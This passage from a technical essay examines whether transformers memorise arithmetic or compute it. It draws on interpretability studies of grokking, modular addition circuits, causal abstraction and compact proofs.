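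The count is less useful when the table fits. A table of sums would take up a tiny share of an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity, but this doesn't show that the model contains one. The sums also have to share that capacity with everything else in the training data. Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15 trillion training tokens amount to about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times what the model could store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model begins to generalise when it can no longer memorise examples one by one, because it has to share information between them. That would favour learning a rule for sums even when a table of them would fit.

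If a full table of answers is too large to fit in a model, the model can't be storing a separate entry for every answer. It could still be using heuristics, which need far less space. For example, a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of final digits, gives the final digit of a product of any length. A model that gets only some five-digit products right might have memorised only some of them.

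Information measures have another limitation, which is easy to miss. Morris and colleagues define what a model has memorised about an example $x$ by comparing it with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data:

$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x \mid \text{reference}) - H(x \mid \text{reference and trained model}),$$

where $H$ is the length of the shortest description of $x$ given the models named. One of their examples is a training text that states the value of $2^{100}$, which has 31 digits. A reference model that can work out powers already predicts those digits, so the trained model saves nothing more, and the example counts as generalisation. This is sensible if the aim is to find out how much a model reveals about its training data. But the trained model might have stored all 31 digits without being able to work out $2^{101}$, and the measure would still be zero. It depends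 on whether the answer is predictable in principle, whereas our question is how this particular network produces it.

### Inputs that the network has not seen

The obvious test is to ask the model a question it hasn't seen, since it can't have stored the answer. Zhang treats failure outside the training data as the sign that a model has stored patterns. Zhang asked three chatbots from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to multiply numbers without tools or written steps. None of them got any product of ten-digit numbers right. On five-digit numbers, Claude scored 10.5 percent and the other two scored zero.

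Failure of this kind is weak evidence of storage, because every physical procedure also has a limited range. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't handle a nine-digit number, but it doesn't contain a table of eight-digit sums. The 36-parameter adder described earlier calculates ten-digit sums, and longer numbers would exceed the precision it was designed for. A transformer can run out of layers, numerical precision or positions it has trained on. Ten-digit multiplication in one pass would strain all of these, so we would expect the zeros from a network with a table and also from one with a procedure that works only on shorter numbers.

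Correct answers to unseen problems can also mislead. Suppose a network has memorised 22 × 17 = 374 and 24 × 17 = 408 but has never seen 23 × 17. The average of the two stored answers is 391, which is correct because a product changes in equal steps when one factor stays fixed and the other increases by one each time. A network that stored every second row of the multiplication table and averaged between rows would therefore get every answer in the missing rows right. Averaging is a small computation, so this network isn't a pure table, but its method is very different from written multiplication.

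The choice of withheld questions matters because random gaps in a grid leave stored neighbours on all sides, which makes interpolation easy. Withholding a whole block of the grid makes interpolation harder, although a network that had learned the equal steps could still extend them across the block.

Wrong answers often reveal more about how a network works than its accuracy does, because two networks with the same accuracy can make completely different errors. The three heuristics from the start of this section gave 886 for 34 × 34, which has the right final digit and the right remainder after division by 9, so its error of 270 is a multiple of 90. A column adder that loses a carry is off by a power of ten. A table with a missing entry might return the answer to a neighbouring question.

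Zhang proposes a more systematic set of tests for researchers who believe they have found a part of a network that does arithmetic. That part should keep working when "3 + 5" becomes "three plus five" or "add 3 and 5". It should also keep working when someone changes the numbers, reorders the problem or adds an irrelevant clause, and in unfamiliar settings that require the same calculation. Zhang says that parts that seem to track arithmetic fail when numbers appear in unexpected formats, but cites no study for this.

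Rephrasing a sum and adding irrelevant clauses are good tests of how general a component is, but they don't separate storage from computation. A calculator computes sums even though it can't read "three plus five", and a network could translate every phrasing of the sum into one internal form and then look up 8 in a table. Singh and Strouse's experiment with commas showed how much format can matter even when the sums stay the same. Irrelevant clauses mostly test whether a model can pick out the calculation it needs to do. Zhang cites the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, in which such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent, but a model can choose the wrong numbers and still add them by a sound procedure.

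Another approach is to compare a model's accuracy on questions that were common in its training data with its accuracy on rare ones. In 2022 Razeghi and colleagues did this with GPT-style models whose training text was public. The models were more accurate on arithmetic questions with numbers that occurred often in that text. A lookup table would produce this pattern, since frequent entries get more training. But a network that computes its answers might also handle rare numbers badly, because it has had less training in turning those tokens into quantities. A common number can also appear in a sum that is rare in the training text. The result is evidence against a procedure that works equally well on all numbers, at least in those early models.

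### Checking the intermediate results

Unlike a lookup table, a procedure uses intermediate results, so researchers can look for those results inside the network. A probe can show, for example, that a carry is readable from the residual stream, and ablation can show that addition fails without some component. Zhang objects that a component whose removal disrupts multiplication might only recognise multiplication problems. The objection is correct, so a stricter test is needed.

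Researchers usually use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They first write the algorithm as a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables determine which, and then match each variable to some part of the network. If the match is right, changing that part should affect the network's output in the same way as changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

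Suppose we think a network does column addition and holds the carry in a particular part. The sum 12 + 15 = 27 has no carry from the units, while 18 + 17 = 35 has one. If we run the algorithm on 12 + 15 but insert the carry from 18 + 17, the tens column becomes 1 + 1 + 1 and the result is 37. We then run the network on 12 + 15 and replace the part that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 18 + 17. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 37. This swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, and the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

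The answer 37 is good evidence of computation because it is wrong for both sums. A component that only recognised addition would not be expected to produce it, and neither would a table with entries for 27 and 35. Baeumel and colleagues' patched answer of 573 is the same kind of evidence, since it was also wrong for both of the sums involved.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how far probes and causal tests can disagree. They trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number $N$ below 1,000, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, and the answer is

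$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

The formula suggests an obvious procedure: find $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by $B$. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15.

Three networks averaged 99.83 percent on combinations of number and base that were missing from the training data. This result rules out a plain table of stored answers, though each test number had appeared in training with other bases, and each test base with other numbers. Capacity alone would not have ruled out a table, because each network has about 18 million weights (by the usual count of $12d^2$ per block), enough for about $6 \times 10^7$ bits, and a table for the whole task would need less than a million bits.

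Probes then seemed to find the procedure, but in some cases they did nearly as well on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. At the position of the token for $D$, a linear probe recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A linear formula that predicted $N/B^D$ directly from the three input numbers reached only 0.50.

To find out what the network used, Darade and Thorat changed only what the answer positions read from the position of $D$, replacing it with what the same position would have supplied for another input. Replacements from inputs with a different $N$ or a different $B$ never changed the answer, although they should have if the answer positions were reading $N/B^D$ there. When the other input differed only in $D$, the network gave that input's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The answer positions therefore took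 only $D$ from this position, even though the quotient was also readable there.

A wider search found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the answer positions mostly by separate routes and combine there. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how they combine, and they point out that the final step might still be structured arithmetic. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a procedure, but it shows that the route inferred from probes was wrong, and that a network doesn't necessarily use an intermediate result just because a probe can read it.

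Interchange interventions have a problem of their own. A network may spread a variable such as the carry over many neurons, so researchers often apply a reversible map $\varphi$ to the whole vector before the swap. The map is supposed to collect the variable into a few coordinates. They swap those coordinates and then undo the map:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{source}})_{\text{carry}},\; \varphi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

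Usually $\varphi$ is a rotation, which gradient descent adjusts until the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible. Using a rotation assumes that the network encodes variables linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear encoding, and researchers have found that networks encode some quantities in other ways.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, when $\varphi$ can be any reversible map, almost any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves it. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, at every layer, some vector would lead to each possible output. Roughly, the map can identify the input from the vector, compute the carry itself and store it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can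 choose a vector that makes the network output 37. Because $\varphi$ does all the arithmetic, a network that looked up every sum in a table would pass as a column adder.

Sutter and colleagues found this in practice with Pythia language models. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They then tested whether the models matched a simple algorithm for the task. With a flexible map, the agreement was close to perfect in models with random weights. They also found matches in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

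It helps to restrict the map to rotations and to test it on new material. With rotations, the agreement followed the model's actual ability much more closely during training, although it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. Testing the flexible map on sentences with different names from those used to fit it also exposed the problem, because the agreement was low. But Sutter and colleagues have no principled rule for how complex a map may be. A match is good evidence of a procedure when the map is simple and works on inputs not used to fit it, and the evidence gets weaker as the map gets more complicated.

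### How long a proof has to be

We can measure a network's complexity by how much work it takes to prove that the network is accurate. Checking a table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 1,000 means checking a million entries, since the entry for 346 + 231 can be right while the entry for 347 + 231 is wrong. The three-neuron column adder from the last section needs only 200 checks, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry. If every column is right, the whole sum is right, so those 200 checks cover all $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers.

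Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Doing so takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which was 99.92 percent on average.

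The networks solved the task with a head whose attention to a number grew by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number went up by one. Nearly all of the attention therefore went to the largest number, which the head copied to the output. Gross and colleagues used the structure of the network to shorten the check. They proved that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it's also right on sequences that mix them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. This proof took about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

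Proofs that relied more on the explanation were shorter still, at around $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70 percent. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. At similar lengths, guarantees were tighter for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

Proof length has an advantage over causal abstraction as a criterion because a complicated map $\varphi$ that did the arithmetic itself wouldn't shorten the proof, which would have to include all of the map's workings. A table has a short proof only if its entries follow a pattern that the proof can use, and in that case the network also has a shorter description.

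A short proof shows that a network has structure beyond a list of answers. The lack of one, however, may only mean that nobody has understood the network yet. Even a good explanation may not lead to a short proof with a useful guarantee. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the simple explanation left out many small weights that looked like noise. These weights hardly affected accuracy, but a proof that doesn't check how they combine has to assume the worst case at every step, and the possible errors multiply. Some of the shortened proofs guaranteed less than 0.001 percent accuracy for networks that were almost always right.

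Noise is likely to be a bigger obstacle in large language models because errors can build up across their many layers. The network used for the maximum task also has no feed-forward layers, which are the subject of Zhang's argument. Researchers have since applied compact proofs to a network with a feed-forward layer, trained on modular addition.

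## Modular addition, from memorising to computing

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, and four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2. Researchers have analysed the workings of small transformers trained on this task more thoroughly than those of almost any other trained network. These transformers are therefore a good test of Zhang's third premise, that gradient descent makes feed-forward layers memorise a table of results.

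Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-block transformer to add modulo 113. The input is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and "=", and the correct output is the token for $a+b$, or for $a+b-113$ if the sum is 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs (3,830 pairs) and kept the other 8,939 for testing. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 17 comes after 16.

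The network could easily store a complete table of all 12,769 answers. It has about 227,000 weights, more than half of them in a feed-forward layer with 512 ReLU neurons. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about 800,000 bits, and the table needs about 87,000.

The network first memorised the training pairs. It soon got all of them right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. In 2022, Power and colleagues had reported similar delayed jumps in two-layer transformers trained on several small algorithmic tasks, and called them grokking.

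If training had stopped after 1,000 passes, the network would have matched Zhang's description. But a table of the training pairs has no answers for the other pairs, and a random guess is right one time in 113. By the end of training, the network must have been doing something other than looking up stored answers.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues worked out what that was from the network's weights and activations. The network places each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $wn$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. It then adds by rotating:

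1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these four values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

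This score is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of 113. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because a full turn leaves the angle unchanged.

On a clock with 12 numbers and $k = 1$, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 10 is at 300° and 4 is at 120°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 120° are −0.5 and 0.87. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 and a sine of 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87, which correspond to 60°, the position of 2. In step 3, the number 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

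With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the next best, which scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. The wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one are mostly different for each frequency. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

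The network still stores the position of each number on each circle, but it uses that position in every sum that contains the number and computes the sums themselves. A single frequency resembles a heuristic, so it can be hard to distinguish a procedure from a well-organised set of heuristics.

### Checking the procedure

The feed-forward layer affects the network's answer almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured the layer's activity along each direction for all input pairs. A multiple of $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation.

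They then found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. When they blocked the ten directions in the feed-forward layer, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would have scored by giving every answer the same probability. These results make it unlikely that a memorised table contributes usefully to the finished network's answers.

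Two measures track the change during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after those frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, and the network was only memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although training and test loss hardly moved. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network was gradually shifting from memory to the rotation procedure. The memorised part faded between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and test loss dropped suddenly only then, after most of the procedure was already in place.

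Broadly the same pattern appeared with other network depths, moduli and amounts of training data. With enough data, the delay disappeared and the network improved on training and unseen pairs at the same time.

### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 multiplies cosines and sines, which Zhang proved a ReLU layer can't do exactly. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two of the four attention heads did part of this step by approximately computing such products. So it matters what happens when attention can't do this.

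In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this with addition modulo 59. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, so its attention layer could only add transformed inputs in fixed proportions. Both models represented the numbers as points on circles. The ordinary transformer used Nanda and colleagues' procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, while the constant-attention transformer used a different procedure they call the pizza.

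The pizza procedure starts from the point halfway between $a$ and $b$. For one frequency, this midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a-b)\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b),\; \sin\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)\Big).$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 0 + 2 and 11 + 3 both have midpoints at 30°, while the midpoint for 9 + 5 is on the other side of the centre, at 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, the position of 2, because 420° is a full turn plus 60°. The network therefore needs to double an angle instead of multiplying two inputs.

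A ReLU layer can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons compute an absolute value exactly, so the pizza algorithm needs no multiplication. Trained networks use a more complicated and more accurate version of this approximation.

The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. When two numbers are opposite each other, like 10 and 4 on a 12-hour clock, their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its output and the clock formula only 75 percent. One circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy, and three gave 91.4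 percent. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the other circles can make up for the weak scores.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention was partly constant. As they let attention vary more, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem that identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information.

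Many networks fit neither description. By a strict criterion, only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve and still got every pair withheld from training right. A table of training pairs couldn't do that, but Zhong and colleagues did not determine how these networks do it.

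### The feed-forward layer as an integral

Zhong and colleagues ran the feed-forward layer on every input and showed that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied the same kind of network, with constant attention and 512 neurons, trained on 80 percent of the pairs modulo 59.

This set-up divides the work almost exactly as Zhang describes, since the feed-forward layer has to produce the result. If Zhang is right, the layer should contain a table.

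Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency. Its key points in some direction $\theta$ on that frequency's circle, so the neuron responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in that direction. Its value points in the direction $2\theta$ on the output circle. The keys are spread fairly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum of their contributions to the score of $c$ would become an integral (leaving out the factor that depends on $a-b$):

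$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) - \theta)\big]\,\cos(wc - 2\theta)\, d\theta \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the score the network has to compute. A real layer has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up narrow rectangles under the curve, one per neuron. For the four frequencies in the main network, the total differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 percent on average.

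This is hard to describe as a table of results, because each neuron is active for about half of all midpoint directions, and so for roughly half of all pairs. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron with its key at 30° would add most to the score of 2. It would also be active when the midpoint is at 60° and the answer is 4, and the other neurons would then have to outweigh it. Someone who looked only at its strongest examples might label it "pairs that sum to 2", which is the same mistake as with the carry neuron in the column adder.

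The network also got every pair right, because gradient descent found a general approximation accurate enough to rank the correct token first. Memorising was therefore not the only solution training could reach.

Yip and colleagues supported their explanation with a compact proof, a kind of guarantee that Gross and colleagues had introduced. They proved from the weights alone, without running the layer on every pair, that the approximation error is at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. This bound is far looser than the true error of 3 to 5 percent, but if the layer were a table of unrelated entries, they would have had to check every pair to prove any bound.

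The analysis was repeated on 150 more networks with different starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its key and its value. Those 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the errors of the integral approximation were below 10 percent for 82 percent of them.

Even the main network didn't use the pizza algorithm alone. The clock formula explained 98 percent of the variation in its output and the pizza formula 86 percent. Most neurons also responded weakly to twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings numbers that are nearly opposite each other close together, so this signal supports the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weak.

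*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that multiplication modulo a prime has the same circular structure as addition, as long as neither number is zero. This matters because a defender of Zhang might reply that addition is the easy case and that the impossibility proof concerns multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, their product is $3^6$, or 1, which is also the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. A network could place each number at an angle given by its exponent and multiply by adding angles. For modulus 113, it would have to store 112 positions to compute 12,544 products.

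### Why the table loses

Training moves away from the memorised table even though the table already gets every training pair right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this happens because the general procedure fits the training pairs equally well with smaller weights.

Their explanation depends on weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights:

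$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ now stands for all the network's weights. Once the answers are right, the network can still lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ by becoming more confident, which means larger logits and usually larger weights. The penalty pushes the other way. If a network contains both a memorised table and a general procedure, training therefore strengthens whichever gives larger logits for the same size of weights. Varma and colleagues call that one more efficient.

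A table has to hold every training pair, so each additional pair makes it less efficient. A general procedure already gets the new pair right and doesn't need to change, so there should be a critical amount of data above which the procedure is more efficient. In grokking, generalisation comes late because the network learns the table faster than the procedure.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. The more pairs these networks had to learn, the larger the weights they needed for a given logit. Networks that used the trigonometric procedure needed weights of the same size regardless of the amount of data.

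The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the general procedure and continued training it on a small part of the same data, which it already answered correctly. When that part was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. A table of so few pairs needs smaller weights than the procedure does. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold.

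Near the critical amount of training data, a network can combine the two solutions. In 200 training runs with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six networks settled at an intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, including one that reached 83 percent.

These results are evidence against the claim that the architecture forces feed-forward layers to memorise, because the same network can memorise or compute depending on how much data it has. Zhang might still be right about tasks with few possible questions, perhaps including the hundred sums of two single digits. Varma and colleagues note that for such tasks, even all the possible questions may be too few to make a general procedure worthwhile.

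Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have seen grokking without it, though it was slower and harder to produce. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked on this task without weight decay or some other regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient solutions, but less strongly than weight decay does.

Accuracy can also fall after grokking for a different reason. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, studied networks that suddenly lost accuracy on both training and unseen pairs. In five failures they examined closely, a single bad update to the output weights, linked to rounding errors in training, caused the drop. New linear decoders, fitted only on training pairs, still recovered the answers to at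 least 98 percent of unseen pairs from the networks' internal vectors, so these networks had not gone back to memorised answers.

### A filter that does the adding

Janati and colleagues also found a problem with a common way of looking for the trigonometric procedure. Researchers record a network's output for all 12,769 pairs, write it as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$, and keep only the waves that depend on $a+b$. If the filtered output is correct, it is tempting to conclude that the network was adding. But this filter does the same thing as replacing the output for each pair with the average over all 113 pairs that have the same sum:

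$$\bar{z}(a,b) = \frac{1}{113}\sum_{t=0}^{112} z(a+t,\; b-t),$$

with $a+t$ and $b-t$ taken modulo 113.

Janati and colleagues applied the filter to a lookup table that contained the answers to 3,830 training pairs and gave zero for everything else. Filtering raised the table's accuracy on unseen pairs from chance level (between 0.76 and 0.91 percent) to 100 percent.

Suppose a table for the 12-hour clock contains 11 + 3 = 2 but has no entry for 10 + 4. The filter averages the stored answers over all pairs that sum to 2, including 11 + 3, so it gives that answer to 10 + 4 as well. The filter has therefore done the addition itself, by grouping pairs by their sum. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps caused the same kind of problem in tests of causal abstraction.

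Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss uses a similar filter but keeps only five frequencies. When Janati and colleagues kept five frequencies of the lookup table, the filtered table got between 24 and 87 percent of unseen pairs right, depending on which five they kept. A version of the table with rescaled entries scored 100 percent with any single frequency. A falling restricted loss is therefore weak evidence that a procedure is forming. In one of Janati and colleagues' training runs, filtered accuracy over all pairs was already 95 percent when the network's unfiltered accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.3 percent.

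The excluded loss is more convincing because it is measured on the training pairs after the waves are removed. When Janati and colleagues removed every wave that depends on $a+b$ from a lookup table, the table kept all its training answers. But in Nanda and colleagues' network, removing just five frequencies damaged the training answers more and more as training continued, well before test accuracy jumped. This supports their account of a gradual change.

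The evidence that the fully trained networks compute their answers is even stronger, because they get unseen pairs right without any filter and Yip and colleagues could read the procedure from the weights.

### Small networks and Zhang's claim

All these findings are compatible with Zhang's paper, which is about models pretrained on natural language. Zhang even predicts that models trained only on arithmetic will represent numbers in a more orderly way, which is consistent with the circles.

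However, this defence conflicts with Zhang's argument, in which text matters mainly because it blurs the embeddings. The claim about feed-forward layers is meant to hold even without that blurring. The modular addition networks are close to that case. They have clean number embeddings and the same kinds of layer, and they learn by gradient descent to predict the next token, yet their feed-forward layers compute the answers. If pretrained models memorise, the reason must be their training data or how they learn from it, rather than what a feed-forward layer can do.

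Zhang suggests such a reason, predicting that the tidy internal structure of a model trained only on school mathematics would disappear if the training data also included varied text. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Zhang offers no experiment that tests it by adding such text.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) made training slightly more varied by giving a two-layer transformer prompts that assign values to letters and then ask for a sum modulo 59. For example, a prompt might set c to 1, b to 17 and a to 42, and ask for b + 19, which is 36. The network has to look up a letter's value in the prompt and also add. They withheld about 30 percent of the number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The network correctly answered 99.4 percent of a test set of these withheld pairs.

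The network learned to add plain numbers first and to use letters later. In the finished network, the attention layers found the values of the letters, and one feed-forward layer did the addition whether a number came from a letter or directly from the sum. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this layer and gave it pairs of numbers, it got 99.94 percent of all pairs right. The layer therefore passes a modest version of Zhang's test of whether an arithmetic component keeps working in new settings. The detailed analysis covers only one trained network.

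*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned modular addition with images instead of number tokens, so the procedure isn't specific to text-like inputs.

Researchers have found periodic number features in large language models too, but these models learn under very different conditions. Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on modular addition, using nearly a third of all possible questions, thousands of times each. Exoo and colleagues had to train their network on about a quarter of the number pairs before it generalised to the rest, whereas no language model is trained on a quarter of all ten-digit sums.

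Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in large models too, but they don't expect the same sharp switch. Their explanation of grokking assumes that there is nothing between a table and a general procedure. Ordinary arithmetic has many partial rules in between, such as rules for the final digit or the rough size of an answer. It also involves carrying from one digit to the next, which modular addition with one token per number avoids.

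## Multi-digit arithmetic in one pass and in written steps

Long multiplication, Zhang's main example, depends on carrying. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that in 23 × 17 we have $a_0 = 3$, $a_1 = 2$, $b_0 = 7$ and $b_1 = 1$. Column $k$ of the answer collects every product of two digits whose positions add up to $k$, plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column to its right:

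$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor t_k/10 \rfloor .$$

The digit to write down is $c_k$. For 23 × 17, the column totals, including carries, are 21, 2 + 3 + 14 = 19, and 1 + 2 = 3, which gives 391. With four-digit factors, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten digit products.

### Fragments of earlier calculations

Much of the case that language models don't really multiply goes back to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). They found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products of small numbers. It became nearly perfect on withheld products of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out calculations gave the same pattern. To see whether the model would grok, or generalise late in training,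 they kept training far past the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of 90,000 dollars, but it still failed on larger products.

The comparison with grokking is a little unfair to GPT-3. The modular addition networks learned to solve pairs left out of training, but those pairs came from a fixed range of numbers, and nobody tested the networks outside it. GPT-3 also did well on left-out pairs within its range, so it can't have been looking up those answers in a plain table, though it had been trained on most of the neighbouring products.

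Dziri and colleagues propose that the model pieces together fragments of calculations it has seen. They drew each calculation as a graph of steps. In 7 × 49, for example, one fragment is multiplying 7 by 9 to get 63, writing 3 and carrying 6. They counted how often the fragments needed for each test problem occurred in the training data, and found that fragments behind correct answers were considerably more common than fragments behind wrong ones. This correlation doesn't settle the question, because a model that had learned a procedure would probably also make fewer mistakes on steps that were more common in its training data. They couldn't look inside GPT-3 to check which explanation was right.

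Another of their results is harder to explain if the model was following a procedure. When the model wrote out its steps for four-digit by two-digit products, a size it hadn't trained on, 82.3 percent of its correct final answers followed at least one wrong step. So the written steps often didn't produce the answer. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised many products during pretraining. It might also have worked out some of the digits without using the written steps.

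They also prove that errors accumulate. In the simplest case, if each of $n$ steps goes wrong independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of getting them all right is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. At 99 percent accuracy per step, that's 78 percent for the 25 digit products in a five-digit multiplication and 37 percent for the 100 in a ten-digit one. The same calculation applies to a person working on paper, so a steep decline in accuracy with length is weak evidence about whether the steps come from memory.

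### A small transformer that learned to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared a network that fails at four-digit multiplication with one of the same design that succeeds. Both were two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch on the same 80,800 products, about 0.1 percent of the 81 million possible. Both networks read and wrote numbers lowest digit first.

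With ordinary training on questions and answers, the network got about 1 percent of products completely right, although about 81 percent of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better. (Size and data can help, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95 percent.)

Bai and colleagues trained the successful network on text that included written steps, then gradually removed them, a method called implicit chain of thought. For 12 × 34, the training text would first include 48 + 360 and the running total 408 before the answer. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. By then the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any intermediate steps.

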